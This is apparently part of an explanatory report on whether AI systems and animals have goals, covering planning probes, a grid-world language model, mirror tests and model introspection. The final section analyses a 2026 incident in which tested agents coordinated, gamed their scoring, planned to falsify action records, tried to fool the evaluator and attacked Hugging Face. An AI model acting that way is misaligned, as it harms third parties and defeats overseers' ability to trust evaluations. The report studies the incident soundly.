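The channels pass the test of altering a supposed representation, since changing them to record a false location sends the mouse to the wrong place. But the network has no memory and receives an image of the whole maze at every step, so it never has to use the channels to find cheese that is out of view. It is therefore doubtful that they count as representations on the stricter reading that excluded the governor's arms.

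### Plans in a box-pushing network

A network that plans ahead is a better candidate, because its future moves do not appear in any image. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has a memory and learned by model-free reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of the game or procedure for searching through moves.

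The researchers read the network's activity with small trained classifiers called probes. For each square of the board, a probe received 32 activations, written g, and had to say in which direction the network would next push a box off that square, if at all. It calculated a score for each possible answer k and chose the highest:

score of k = wₖ · g

Here wₖ is a list of 32 weights that the probe learned for that answer, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. The probes did far better than similar probes that received only the board. This comparison matters because if a probe could work out the answer from the board, its success would be no evidence about the network.

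The answers for all the squares together usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded routes became more accurate. In some levels, an early route was blocked, and a longer one replaced it.

To find out whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's own weights to the activations:

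new g = g + wₖ

The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. Edits to the player's path succeeded in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the network layer, compared with about 30 per cent for random weights of similar size. Edits to the path of a box succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random weights.

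### Why editing is stronger evidence than reading

Suppose one activation makes the network push a box to the right, and a second activation rises whenever the first does but doesn't affect what the network does. A probe can predict the push perfectly from the second activation. Only editing the activations shows which one causes the push, because raising the second changes the probe's prediction but not the push.

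In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a similar Sokoban-playing network channel by channel and found that many individual channels directly indicated the future path of a box or the player. Earlier probes had drawn on these channels, but also on others that were merely correlated with them. When the researchers tried to change the network's next move by editing the player's path, they succeeded 53 per cent of the time with the channels and 21 per cent with a probe. Editing the boxes' paths succeeded 86 per cent of the time with the channels and 83 per cent with a probe.

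Editing can also mislead, because a large enough change may disrupt the network in a way that happens to look like success. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore requires an edit to change the intended information without corrupting the rest, and to have a different effect from random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. The Sokoban results meet much of this standard. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 58 per cent. Erasing 37 other channels reduced it by 10 per cent, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels by 41 per cent, so the number of channels erased does not explain the difference between path channels and the others.

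They also worked out how the network builds a plan. Short pieces of path appear next to the boxes and targets and grow towards each other, one square at a time. When a path runs into a wall, negative activation spreads back along it and erases it. If two paths compete for the same box, the one with stronger activation suppresses the other. The weights that extend the paths encode where each move leads, so the network has learned part of a model of the game, as one would expect from the theorem about agents with many goals.

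Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimiser", a term from 2019 for a trained system that pursues its own goal through internal reasoning. As evidence, they point out that the network chooses paths by a different standard from the one used in training. Training penalised every step, but the network's activations do not measure a path's length. The network picks whichever path connects first, usually the shorter one, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

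This is good evidence that the network plans. Its plans are representations in the strict sense, because they stand for pushes it has not yet made, guide its moves and can be wrong. The evidence for an internal goal is weaker. Bush and colleagues' edits changed the route, but the boxes still had to end up on the targets. The tendency to start paths at the targets is built into the network's weights, and neither study identifies a state that could be changed to make the network seek a different outcome, such as pushing the boxes onto bare floor.

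### A language model in a grid world

A sentence in a prompt can give a language model a new destination without retraining. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and others examined what happens inside such a model, using GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI has published. They gave the model a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model reasoned in words, chose one move and then received the updated grid.

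The model attempted each of 300 grids ten times. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to dense mazes. The researchers calculated the shortest paths and counted a move as correct if it lay on one. On the smallest grids, 97 per cent of the model's moves were correct, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. It made no mistakes on open grids, but only 67 per cent of its moves were correct in the densest mazes.

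They then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped rows with columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder, and none significantly affected the model's performance. The mouse that had learned to go to the top right corner would presumably have failed this test.

In the main experiments, the model could always see the whole grid. The researchers also tried hiding the parts it had not yet visited, but it then backtracked needlessly and walked into known dead ends, as did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more advanced model at the time. More recent models may do better, but the main results apply only to a goal that was always visible.

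### The useless key

In another set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When two paths were equally short and the key lay on one of them, the model picked it up in 67 per cent of runs.

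The 75 per cent figure is less striking than it sounds. About 97 per cent of the model's moves on the grids without a door were optimal, so there were few mistakes to analyse. In an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead closer to any given square, so perhaps half of the mistaken moves would have been towards the key by chance.

The researchers suggest that the instruction to reach the goal may have competed with associations from training, since picking up keys usually means progress in a game. A network trained by Langosco and colleagues did something similar. It was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it earned rewards for opening chests with keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it still routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. But that network had learned from rewards alone, whereas the language model's prompt explained how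 keys worked and stressed that it must pick up the key before opening the door. The language model's attraction to keys may therefore have come partly from the prompt.

### Maps and plans before and after reasoning

The researchers also trained probes to identify what was on each square of the grid from the language model's activity just before it began to reason and just after it finished. Before reasoning, a linear probe correctly identified 39 per cent of the squares on 11 by 11 grids, while a small neural network correctly identified 76 per cent. The neural network probe rarely missed the agent or the goal, but it also gave these labels to neighbouring squares, and it was poor at locating walls. Even on the largest grids, the positions it rated most likely for the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off. After reasoning, the overall accuracy of the decoded maps fell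 from 75 to 60 per cent.

Arghal and colleagues treat the decoded maps as the model's beliefs about the grid, so some of its mistakes might have been sensible given a wrong map. On average, 58 per cent of its wrong moves would have been correct on the decoded map. Overall, however, about 87 per cent of its moves were correct on the true grid, compared with 82.5 per cent on the decoded map. If the decoded map captured what the model believed, one would expect the second figure to be higher.

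The researchers think this happened because they had reduced a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several possible positions for each, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. But allowing more positions also makes any move more likely to count as correct, so this result is inconclusive.

Other probes predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. They could not use one predicted move to help predict the next, which made them less able to compute a plan themselves. The best probe got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards. For longer plans, the activity before reasoning was more informative. From that activity, the probe got the first five moves all right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Reasoning seems to make the next move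 easier to read from the model's activity, but later moves harder to read.

As a control, the researchers varied the size of the probes. If the probes were solving the mazes themselves, larger ones should have done better, but the largest did not consistently beat the medium-sized one. But random guessing, which scores 0.1 per cent, is a weak baseline because real paths often continue in a straight line. A probe that always predicted "right" five times in a row might also beat it. A probe given only the first move and the typical shapes of paths would be a better comparison.

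Finally, they replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. They tested three layers one at a time, and the replacement never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, even when the activations replaced were those at the symbols for the altered squares. Replacing activations in every layer at once did change the move. When both grids had the same correct move, the replacement never changed the model's choice in 144 attempts, so the procedure had not simply disrupted the model.

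This evidence is weaker than that from the Sokoban network, where editing one layer could change the whole route. Replacing the activations for the goal square in every layer is almost the same as rewriting the prompt, so it shows that the model responds to the goal's position, but not where or how the model stores that position. The researchers suggest that the information is spread across layers, which could well be true, but so far their maps and plans show only what a probe can read.

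### Can a classifier detect goal-directedness itself?

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect whether a system pursues any goal at all, without saying which. They start from two ways of producing a policy, a rule that says what to do in each situation. One is to choose a reward at random and find a policy that is good at earning it. The other is to choose the policy itself at random. A given policy π is more goal-directed if it is more likely to have come from the first method:

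G(π) = P(π | chosen to earn a reward) / P(π | chosen at random)

A classifier can estimate this ratio, G, if both methods produce equally many policies. If it gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy was chosen to earn a reward, G is 0.8/0.2, or 4. In 10,000 small artificial environments, the most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, since policies that earn rewards tend to keep moving and reach more states.

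For a language model, they compared sparse training, which gives feedback on few steps, with dense training, which gives feedback on many. They reasoned that an agent needs foresight to earn rare rewards. They trained versions of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, with feedback on either every token (a word or word fragment) in the text or a single token chosen at random. A classifier applied to the models' activations could distinguish the two kinds of training, even in models trained on a different set of problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens in between.

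Xu and Rivera call these results preliminary. The classifier clearly detected a trace of the training method, but much more evidence would be needed to show that it detected goal-directedness. Learning from one random fragment of a solution does not obviously require more foresight than learning from every fragment.

Rajcic and Søgaard, who also object to behavioural measures, think such probes wrongly assume that goals are inside the system and can be listed. Two systems could pursue the same outcome by entirely different mechanisms, so a probe trained on one might fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on the system's surroundings. For example, a mouse might search for something yellow and reliably find cheese, even though nothing inside the mouse distinguishes cheese from other yellow things.

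To support the first point, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups, and gave the networks' weights to another classifier. It could not identify which task a network had learned. This shows that weights can be hard to read, but these networks did not pursue anything. The classifier also received raw weights, whereas the maze and Sokoban studies examined activity during a task. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same planning mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately, so different systems can solve a problem in the same way.

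The objection about listing goals is more persuasive. Mini and colleagues say that their mouse has several goals, which depend on context. One could equally say that it has a single goal, to reach the cheese if it is near and the corner otherwise. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour and fit the 11 channels equally well. A researcher can still identify which states steer the mouse without deciding how many goals it has.

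### Is a goal in the prompt the system's own?

The language model went to the square marked as the goal because of an instruction in its prompt, much as the destination of Brooks's robot Toto depended on which button someone pressed. The better candidate for an internal goal is whatever state the network enters after processing the prompt, since the prompt itself is outside the network. Nobody has yet isolated such a state in GPT-OSS-20B.

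A goal can come from someone else and still explain what a system does. A taxi driver gets the address from a passenger, but the address determines the route the driver takes. The driver also has reasons for accepting passengers, such as earning a living, that remain after the trip. The address is the driver's own goal during the trip if "own" means that the goal currently guides behaviour, but only the reasons for driving qualify if it means that the goal persists without anyone supplying it.

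In the second sense, reaching the square marked as the goal is not the language model's own goal, but an attraction to keys might be. An experimenter could test this by removing every mention of keys and doors from the instructions and labelling the same square first as a key and then as a floor tile. If the model still made detours to the square only when it was labelled as a key, the attraction would have to come from training.

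The mouse in the maze had no prompt, and its designers wanted it to reach the cheese, not the corner. If something in the network specifies the corner as an outcome, then the corner is more plausibly the mouse's own goal, in this second sense, than the marked square is the language model's. Mini and colleagues came closest to finding such a specification when they added a pattern of activations that drew the mouse further into the corner. But they had obtained the pattern by comparing a maze with a version whose open squares reached higher up, so adding it may have changed where the network represented the corner as being rather than how strongly the mouse sought it. Subtracting the pattern did not make the mouse less likely to go there.

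## Scales of agency and self-awareness

The box-pushing network in the previous section plans its moves, but nobody has found an internal state that could be changed to make it seek a different outcome. A thermostat has such a state, its dial setting, but does not plan. Calling only one of them an agent would hide this difference, which is why many authors prefer to speak of degrees of agency. Another reason is that every animal descends from single cells and grows from one, and it is hard to say at which step an agent first appeared. But these authors disagree about what makes one system more of an agent than another.

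### How a creature finds out what works

In the 1990s Dennett sorted creatures by how they test their options. Darwinian creatures act in ways fixed at birth, and natural selection removes those whose behaviour fails. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions and repeat the ones that bring a reward. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, try out actions in an inner model first, so a bad idea can fail without harming them. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools they get from their culture, especially words.

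The bacterium *E. coli* is mostly Darwinian. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it dislikes behaves like a Skinnerian creature. If it stops before experiencing the new result of pressing, it looks Popperian, although the stored predictions described earlier could produce the same behaviour without any planning. Since one rat can do both, the scale seems better suited to classifying ways of choosing than whole animals. Language models fit the scale awkwardly because they learn from human writing, and so start with Gregory's tools without first having to survive as Darwinian creatures.

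### Which tools work on a system

The biologist Michael Levin ranks systems by the methods that predict and control them most efficiently. One has to alter a mechanical clock's parts to change what it does, but one can change a thermostat's setting and ignore its wiring. A dog responds to rewards, and a person to reasons. The further up the scale a system is, the less an experimenter needs to know about its mechanism. Levin thinks that experiments should decide where a system belongs, and that philosophers cannot settle it in advance.

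The thermostat's step on the scale matches this report's definition of an internal goal. The governor belongs below it with the clock, because changing the speed it maintains under a given load requires altering its arms or gears. *E. coli* also ranks low with respect to its targets, because stopping it from seeking a chemical can require removing a receptor. A language-model agent would rank near the top, because its operator can redirect it with a sentence.

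But a sentence might give the system a reason to weigh against others, or it might act as a setting, like the button that chose the robot Toto's destination. Levin's scale measures how well a method of control works, which an observer can find out without knowing what happens inside the system.

### How far ahead a system looks

Friston's 2018 essay "Am I Self-Conscious?" addressed a problem for his own theory. If the free energy principle applies to everything that persists, it might seem to imply that evolution is conscious. He answered that natural selection reduces surprise in the present, by eliminating some competing organisms and keeping others, without comparing the results of different selections in advance. A self-conscious system compares the results of actions it has not yet taken, so it has to model their consequences.

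This is a plausible account of planning, but its requirements are too weak for an account of self-consciousness, because the simulated agent that planned routes through a maze of black and white squares also compared the consequences of its moves.

*Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) applies the idea to goal-directedness in general. It ranks systems by the "temporal depth" of their generative models, meaning how far into the past and future a model lets the system infer events. A cooling cup of tea ranks low because, although it reliably approaches room temperature, it has no model of what different actions would lead to. Evolution and single cells also rank low. Someone who adds cold milk to the tea ranks high because she acts on a belief about what the milk will do.

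For a system that plans, they describe the expected free energy of an action as

expected cost − expected information gain

If the tea is equally likely to be too hot or drinkable, a cautious sip that settles the question provides ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information, while waiting without testing it provides none. The sip is therefore the better choice if its expected penalty is less than 0.69 nats above that of waiting.

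Beni and Friston also call simple processes Markovian, meaning that their next state depends only on their present one, and call planners non-Markovian. This contrast depends on what one includes in the present state. The tea drinker's next movement may also depend only on her present state, if that state includes the beliefs in her brain. She differs from the cup in that some of her present states carry information about actions she might take.

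The paper gives no procedure for measuring temporal depth in a real organism. *E. coli*, for example, retains a trace of the past few seconds in its methylation but shows no sign of comparing future actions. Whether it has a little temporal depth or none depends on how much weight the measure should give to the past.

Beni and Friston defend their scale against Levin's more uniform view of goals. They argue that cells working together to form an organ may have some kind of goal, but not the kind a person has when she plans. This seems right, but their own distinction requires evidence that the system itself has the model, and not only the scientist studying it. A free energy description does not provide that evidence, as the example of the governor showed.

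### What a system maintains for itself

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, start from self-maintenance. They separate four conditions:

- Autonomy means that a system makes and renews the structures that keep it going, as a cell rebuilds its enzymes and membrane.
- Goal-directedness means that its activity favours its own survival when something disturbs it.
- Agency means that it also adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation, using an internal structure that it maintains itself.
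- Open-endedness means that it can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as success.

This view resembles the enactive account of the bacterium but makes anticipation a condition of agency. "Goal-directedness" also has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of this report. A thermostat is not goal-directed in this sense, because people chose its target temperature and its survival does not depend on reaching it.

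López-Díaz and Gershenson place systems in a partial order, in which some profiles cannot be ranked against each other. For example, a system that renews its parts but cannot anticipate ranks neither above nor below one that anticipates but cannot renew its parts. They deny that the order represents a series of stages that evolution had to follow.

One proposed test for anticipation, described as preliminary, has two parts. In the first, a researcher uses an animal's surroundings and past states to predict how well it will do, then checks whether adding a candidate internal state improves the prediction. In the second, the researcher disrupts that state and checks whether the animal's choices get worse. In a hypothetical example, recordings from a mouse's brain reduce the error in predicting whether it will reach water from 40 to 25 per cent, and disrupting the recorded activity reduces the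 mouse's success rate from 80 to 60 per cent. The state would then pass both parts of the test.

The disruption matters for the same reason that editing a network, instead of only probing it, matters. The predictive gain also matters, because disrupting a simple feedback mechanism could make the mouse succeed less often without showing that it had anticipated anything.

### Where the orders disagree

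The table compares four systems on two of these scales. Beni and Friston discuss feedback devices, single cells and animals that anticipate. López-Díaz and Gershenson profile a fixed controller, an autonomous cell and a language model on its own. The entries for the rat and the language-model agent apply their criteria to evidence from other sources.

| System | How far ahead it models its actions (Beni and Friston) | Conditions it meets (López-Díaz and Gershenson) |
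|---|---|---|
| Governor | Not at all | None, since people make its parts and chose its task |
| Bacterium | No sign of looking ahead, but it retains a trace of the last few seconds | Autonomy and goal-directedness; agency is uncertain |
| Rat | At least a short route | Autonomy, goal-directedness and probably agency |
| Language-model agent | Many steps, if its written plans count | None, since people supply its hardware, energy and standards of success |

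The rat's entry in the middle column is based on the hippocampal sequences that traced the path it was about to take. The language-model agent's entry is more doubtful, because a written plan shows that the system can describe future steps, not that it will follow them.

If written plans count, the language-model agent ranks above the bacterium in temporal depth and below it in self-maintenance. Measuring either system further would not make the two rankings match, because each scale measures something the other leaves out. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that a language model could become part of a larger machine that repaired itself and maintained its own sensors. The whole machine might then be an agent, even though the model's ability to plan had not changed.

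### Three kinds of self-awareness

Friston's proposal links looking ahead with having a model of oneself, but "self-awareness" covers several abilities that can come apart.

A body model keeps track of which things belong to one's body and where they are. Many people begin to feel that a rubber hand is theirs if they watch it being stroked while their own hidden hand is stroked in the same way. *Embodiment of an artificial limb in mice* reports behavioural signs of a similar effect in mice. This suggests that mice combine sight and touch to work out what belongs to their bodies, but it doesn't show that they think about themselves.

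Another ability is to model oneself as the cause of outcomes. In Beni and Friston's account, a planner treats its own action as one of the hidden causes of what it senses. The rat at the lever has at least a simple version of this, since it knows what pressing produces. The chicks that chased their food cup away seem mostly not to have known what their walking would do. Even the rat might know only what pressing does and have no idea of a self that presses.

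Reportable self-knowledge is the ability to describe one's own states or dispositions accurately. People have this ability to some extent, and language models produce sentences that look like such descriptions. A system could have this ability without having a body.

### Mice at the mirror

In the usual test of visual self-recognition, described in *Behavioural Changes in Mice after Getting Accustomed to the Mirror*, the experimenter marks an animal's body and watches whether the animal inspects or touches the mark when it sees its reflection in a mirror. Children do not pass until about the age of two. Chimpanzees, dolphins, elephants and magpies are among the animals reported to pass.

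In *Visuotactile integration facilitates mirror-induced self-directed behavior through activation of hippocampal neuronal ensembles*, Yokose, Marks and Kitamura (2024) put ink on the heads of mice and measured how much the mice groomed the marked area. The mice groomed it more when they could feel the ink as well as see it. The NIH grant summary *Neural circuit mechanisms for a mirror-induced self-directed behavior* reports that marked mice groomed more only when they could see a mirror, so feeling the ink was not enough to increase grooming.

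*Mice pass the mirror test, a classic indicator of self-recognition* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, reports that the mice passed only if they were used to mirrors, had lived with other mice that looked like them, and were marked with a fairly large ink spot. Popular Science's *Mice may be able to recognize their own reflections* likewise reports that the mice needed strong sensory cues to pass.

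Yokose and colleagues then used a drug-controlled method to inhibit neurons in either the upper or the lower part of the hippocampus, and both reduced the mirror-induced grooming. Some neurons in the lower part were active during the mice's earlier exposure to the mirror and again when the mice returned to it, and these neurons were necessary for the grooming. They also responded when the mice met another mouse of their own strain.

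Yokose and colleagues suggest that these neurons store a visual image of the self, which mice develop through mirrors and social contact. Since the neurons also respond to other mice, a simpler possibility is that they store what mice of this strain normally look like, so that a white patch on a dark head stands out in the mirror. The mouse would still have to connect the patch it saw with the ink it felt, which requires a body model but not necessarily an idea of itself as an individual.

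The role of touch in the experiment fits this simpler explanation, because a mouse that recognised its own reflection should groom a mark it could see but not feel. Researchers could test this further by showing a mouse a live video of a marked companion while touching the mouse's own head in the same place. If it groomed itself as much as it did at the mirror, a match between sight and touch would be enough to explain the behaviour.

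In *Self-recognition in primates*, Heyes (1996) questions whether the traditional mirror test on apes measures self-recognition at all, and whether self-recognition would show that an animal has a concept of itself. To use a mirror, an animal might only need to distinguish signals that depend on its own body from other signals. Animals already do something similar when they move around without bumping into things.

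Training makes the results even harder to interpret. According to *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque*, macaques do not seem to recognise themselves spontaneously but can learn to after brief training, and simple conditioned responses can look like self-recognition. The paper still describes the link between one's own movements and those in the mirror as an important first step.

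*Can mirror self-recognition in mice unpack the neural underpinnings of self-awareness?* (2024), a commentary on the mouse study, proposes comparing mice with apes to divide self-awareness into its components. Such a comparison is a better use of the results than deciding whether mice are self-aware. The study is good evidence that mice can combine what they see in a mirror with what they feel, but much weaker evidence that they have a concept of themselves.

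### Can language models report what is happening inside them?

Unlike a mouse, a language model can tell an experimenter what it has noticed. But it has learned from many human descriptions of thoughts and feelings, so its reports can be convincing whether or not they are true. To check a report, researchers therefore need to know the right answer in advance.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether language models could notice changes he made to their internal activity. He recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept and added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that researchers might do this, and he asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. When he injected the pattern at the most effective strength, about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude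 Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials.

In 100 trials in which Lindsey injected nothing, the model never claimed to detect a thought. He also asked questions whose correct answer was "no", to check that the injection was not making the model say "yes" more often. He counted a detection only if the model reported it before naming the concept, because after naming it the model could have inferred the injection from its own words.

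These controls make it likely that the internal change caused the reports, at least in the successful trials. But the model missed most injections, and the method's success varied with injection strength. Noticing an artificial change is also different from knowing why one gave an ordinary answer, just as a person might notice a sudden ringing in the ears without knowing how hearing works.

In the same year, Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether language models can describe dispositions they acquired in training. They trained GPT-4o on examples in which it always chose the riskier of two options, but the examples never described the choices as risky. When asked about itself, the model reported a greater inclination to take risks than versions trained differently reported. Models trained to write insecure computer code similarly rated their own code as less secure.

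The comparison with other versions shows that training affected the model's self-descriptions, but not that the model examined its own disposition. Training might have made a general style more likely, in which the model both makes bold choices and calls itself bold. Its description would then be accurate, but the same change would have caused both the description and the choices.

A stricter test is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another system that has learned from observing it. In a 2025 study, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained other models on records of the first models' behaviour. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model predicted its own behaviour correctly about 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly about 32 per cent of the time. GPT-4o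 was generally the more capable model, so the difference suggests that Llama had some information about itself that its past behaviour did not provide. The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a long story.

Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no such advantage when they tested 21 openly available models in 2025. They asked the models questions about language, such as which of two sentences was grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than one would expect from its similarity to other models.

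These results are compatible, because a model might have access to some of its states and not others. More recent models may also do better. Current evidence supports limited and unreliable self-knowledge. When a model describes itself accurately, researchers still have to check whether another model, or a change in general style, could produce the same description.

### Does having a goal require a self?

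A thermostat has an internal goal in this report's sense, but it has no model of its body or of the effects of its actions, and it cannot report anything. The robot Toto may be a better example for readers who doubt that a thermostat's setting counts as a goal. Toto needed information about its position to reach its destination, but it could have had the same goal without any information about its shape or the ability to report where it was going.

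A body model helps an animal pursue some goals, such as fitting through a gap, but it does not specify which goals the animal has. A model of one's own actions matters more. If the rat didn't know that pressing produced food, disliking the food would give it no reason to press less. But this knowledge is about how to reach an outcome, not which outcome to pursue, and an animal could want water without knowing how to get it. Friston's link between planning and a model of one's future actions is therefore easier to defend than the claim that having any goal requires such a model would be.

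People can reflect on a goal and decide whether to keep it. A prisoner on hunger strike, for instance, can ask whether the law is still worth the suffering. This ability matters for some purposes, such as judging whether someone is responsible for a choice. But if a goal were one's own only with this ability, the rat that stops working for one food and continues working for another would have no goals of its own, and we would need a different word for the state that explains its choice.

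A system's accurate report of its own tendencies doesn't establish that it has a corresponding internal goal. A model can accurately describe itself as inclined to take risks without containing a state that specifies risk as an outcome. Similarly, a person can know that they interrupt others without having the goal of interrupting them.

### Does a scale settle the dispute?

Scales of agency and self-awareness remove one source of disagreement, the assumption that either a bacterium and a person have the same capacity or one of them lacks it entirely. They also suggest better experiments. For example, López-Díaz and Gershenson's test of anticipation could show that a state that seemed to predict an animal's future had no effect on its choices.

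The main dispute reappears in the choice of scale. An instrumentalist can accept Levin's scale, which places systems according to which description is most useful for predicting and controlling them. A representationalist is more likely to accept temporal depth, as long as the model is really in the system. An enactivist will prefer a scale that puts self-maintenance first, and will give little weight to how far ahead a language model can plan if nothing is at stake for it. Averaging the three scales into one score would only hide the disagreement in the choice of weights.

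A system's position on a scale also does not show whether one of its inner states specifies an outcome. The thermostat ranks low on nearly every scale but has such a state, while the box-pushing network plans well and may not have one.

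## Whether language-model agents have goals

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each agent was a language model run in a loop, in which it chose an action, saw the result and continued. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the main motive seemed to be to find out how the test was scored. They describe what the agents believed, wanted and hoped for, and it would be hard to recount the events without such words. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether these words describe anything in the agents.

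### The evidence for a motive

Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and return a string of characters as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct string for any task without breaking into anything.

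The agents kept going, whereas an agent that wanted only the right answer would have stopped there. They had read the research paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had got the string in the wrong way. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this check, and attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked.

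In fact OpenAI had not included such a check, so any of the agents could have passed by submitting the string. We can't explain what they did without mentioning a scorer that existed only in what they had read and told one another. The mice that ran to the edge of a missing wall made a similar mistake, but the agents could reread theirs in their own notes, so it is less clear that the false belief was inside them.

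Wijk and colleagues also used software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. The software found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents, in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and in gaining access or credentials that the group could share in 66. It also found that 25 had received an assignment and 21 wanted to help their peers. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labelled about 60 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or records.

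These figures are rough. The investigators had no time to check the sorting in detail, and the software that did it was GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. The order of events is better evidence that the agents cared more about the scorer than about solutions, because they already had the strings and many were sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

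The agents' written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, since a model's description of itself can be wrong. But the agents wrote it before they acted, and they don't seem to have written it for the scorer. The reasoning included plans to falsify the record of their actions, yet they showed little sign of trying to change the reasoning itself.

### Other descriptions that fit

One of the investigators also wrote about the attack for the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a reader suggested a simpler description. In this description, the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. The agents could still be interested in the scorer, but as a means to passing. The description also fits the behaviour of one agent that prepared an experiment on the scorer to benefit the group. It cancelled the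 experiment after estimating that it had less than a 5 per cent chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20 per cent chance of making the agent fail its own task.

Other agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Most had little to lose, because they had almost used up their computing budgets or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, but the others persuaded it. Agents also shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the investigators did not notice any agents leaving the work to others. Some agents may therefore have wanted the group to succeed.

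The agents may also have been following instructions. Many messages on the board were assignments, and according to one researcher, OpenAI had trained the agents to work with other agents in certain cases.

The agents may also have been playing a part. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as a system that plays a character and chooses words to suit it. On a board full of excited messages about a joint break-in, another hacker would be a suitable character. This would explain why more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack so quickly. One agent said it joined because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Role play is a weaker explanation of why the first agents started to investigate the scorer, since they had no group to imitate.

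A version of the devaluation test could distinguish between these descriptions. If an experimenter convinced new agents that the scorer checks only the string, agents that wanted to pass would submit it and stop. Agents that wanted to help the group would tell the others first, and agents playing hackers might continue the attack. OpenAI had withdrawn the model behind about 95 per cent of the attackers, so the investigators could not run this experiment on it.

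The closest thing to such a test happened by accident. One coordinating agent pursued the possibility that Hugging Face's computers also ran the programs it had to break into. Other agents looked for a connection and found none, and the coordinator then seemed to drop the attack. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

### Goals as the best explanation

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) apply interpretationism to language models. They take a system to have a desire if the best explanation of its behaviour includes that desire, together with suitable beliefs. Like Dennett's intentional stance, interpretationism does not require a separate inner state for each desire.

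The case that the Hugging Face agents had goals is fairly good by this standard. A desire to pass and a belief in a strict scorer together explain why agents forged records, looked for the scorer's code and warned newcomers not to look at the string for their own task. Without them, each behaviour would need a separate explanation. The approach also rules out some attributions, such as the claim that a language model's only goal is to predict the next word. Developers do use that task in the first stage of training, but it does not explain why agents that already had the right answer kept working for days.

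Interpretationism has more trouble when several explanations fit equally well. Dennett accepted that there may then be no further fact about which is correct. That conclusion seems premature here, because the rival explanations predict different behaviour in an experiment nobody has done.

An interpreter also has to decide which system has the goal. The agent that started the message board was running out of budget when a new agent arrived with the same task, so it passed on its notes, and the new agent organised much of the later work. No single agent carried out the whole project. One could attribute the goal to each agent in turn, to the model they shared, or to the group. Attributing it to the group is reasonable for predicting what would happen on the board, but it is a poor way to predict whether a particular agent would agree to sacrifice its own task.

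### Reading beliefs and desires from the inside

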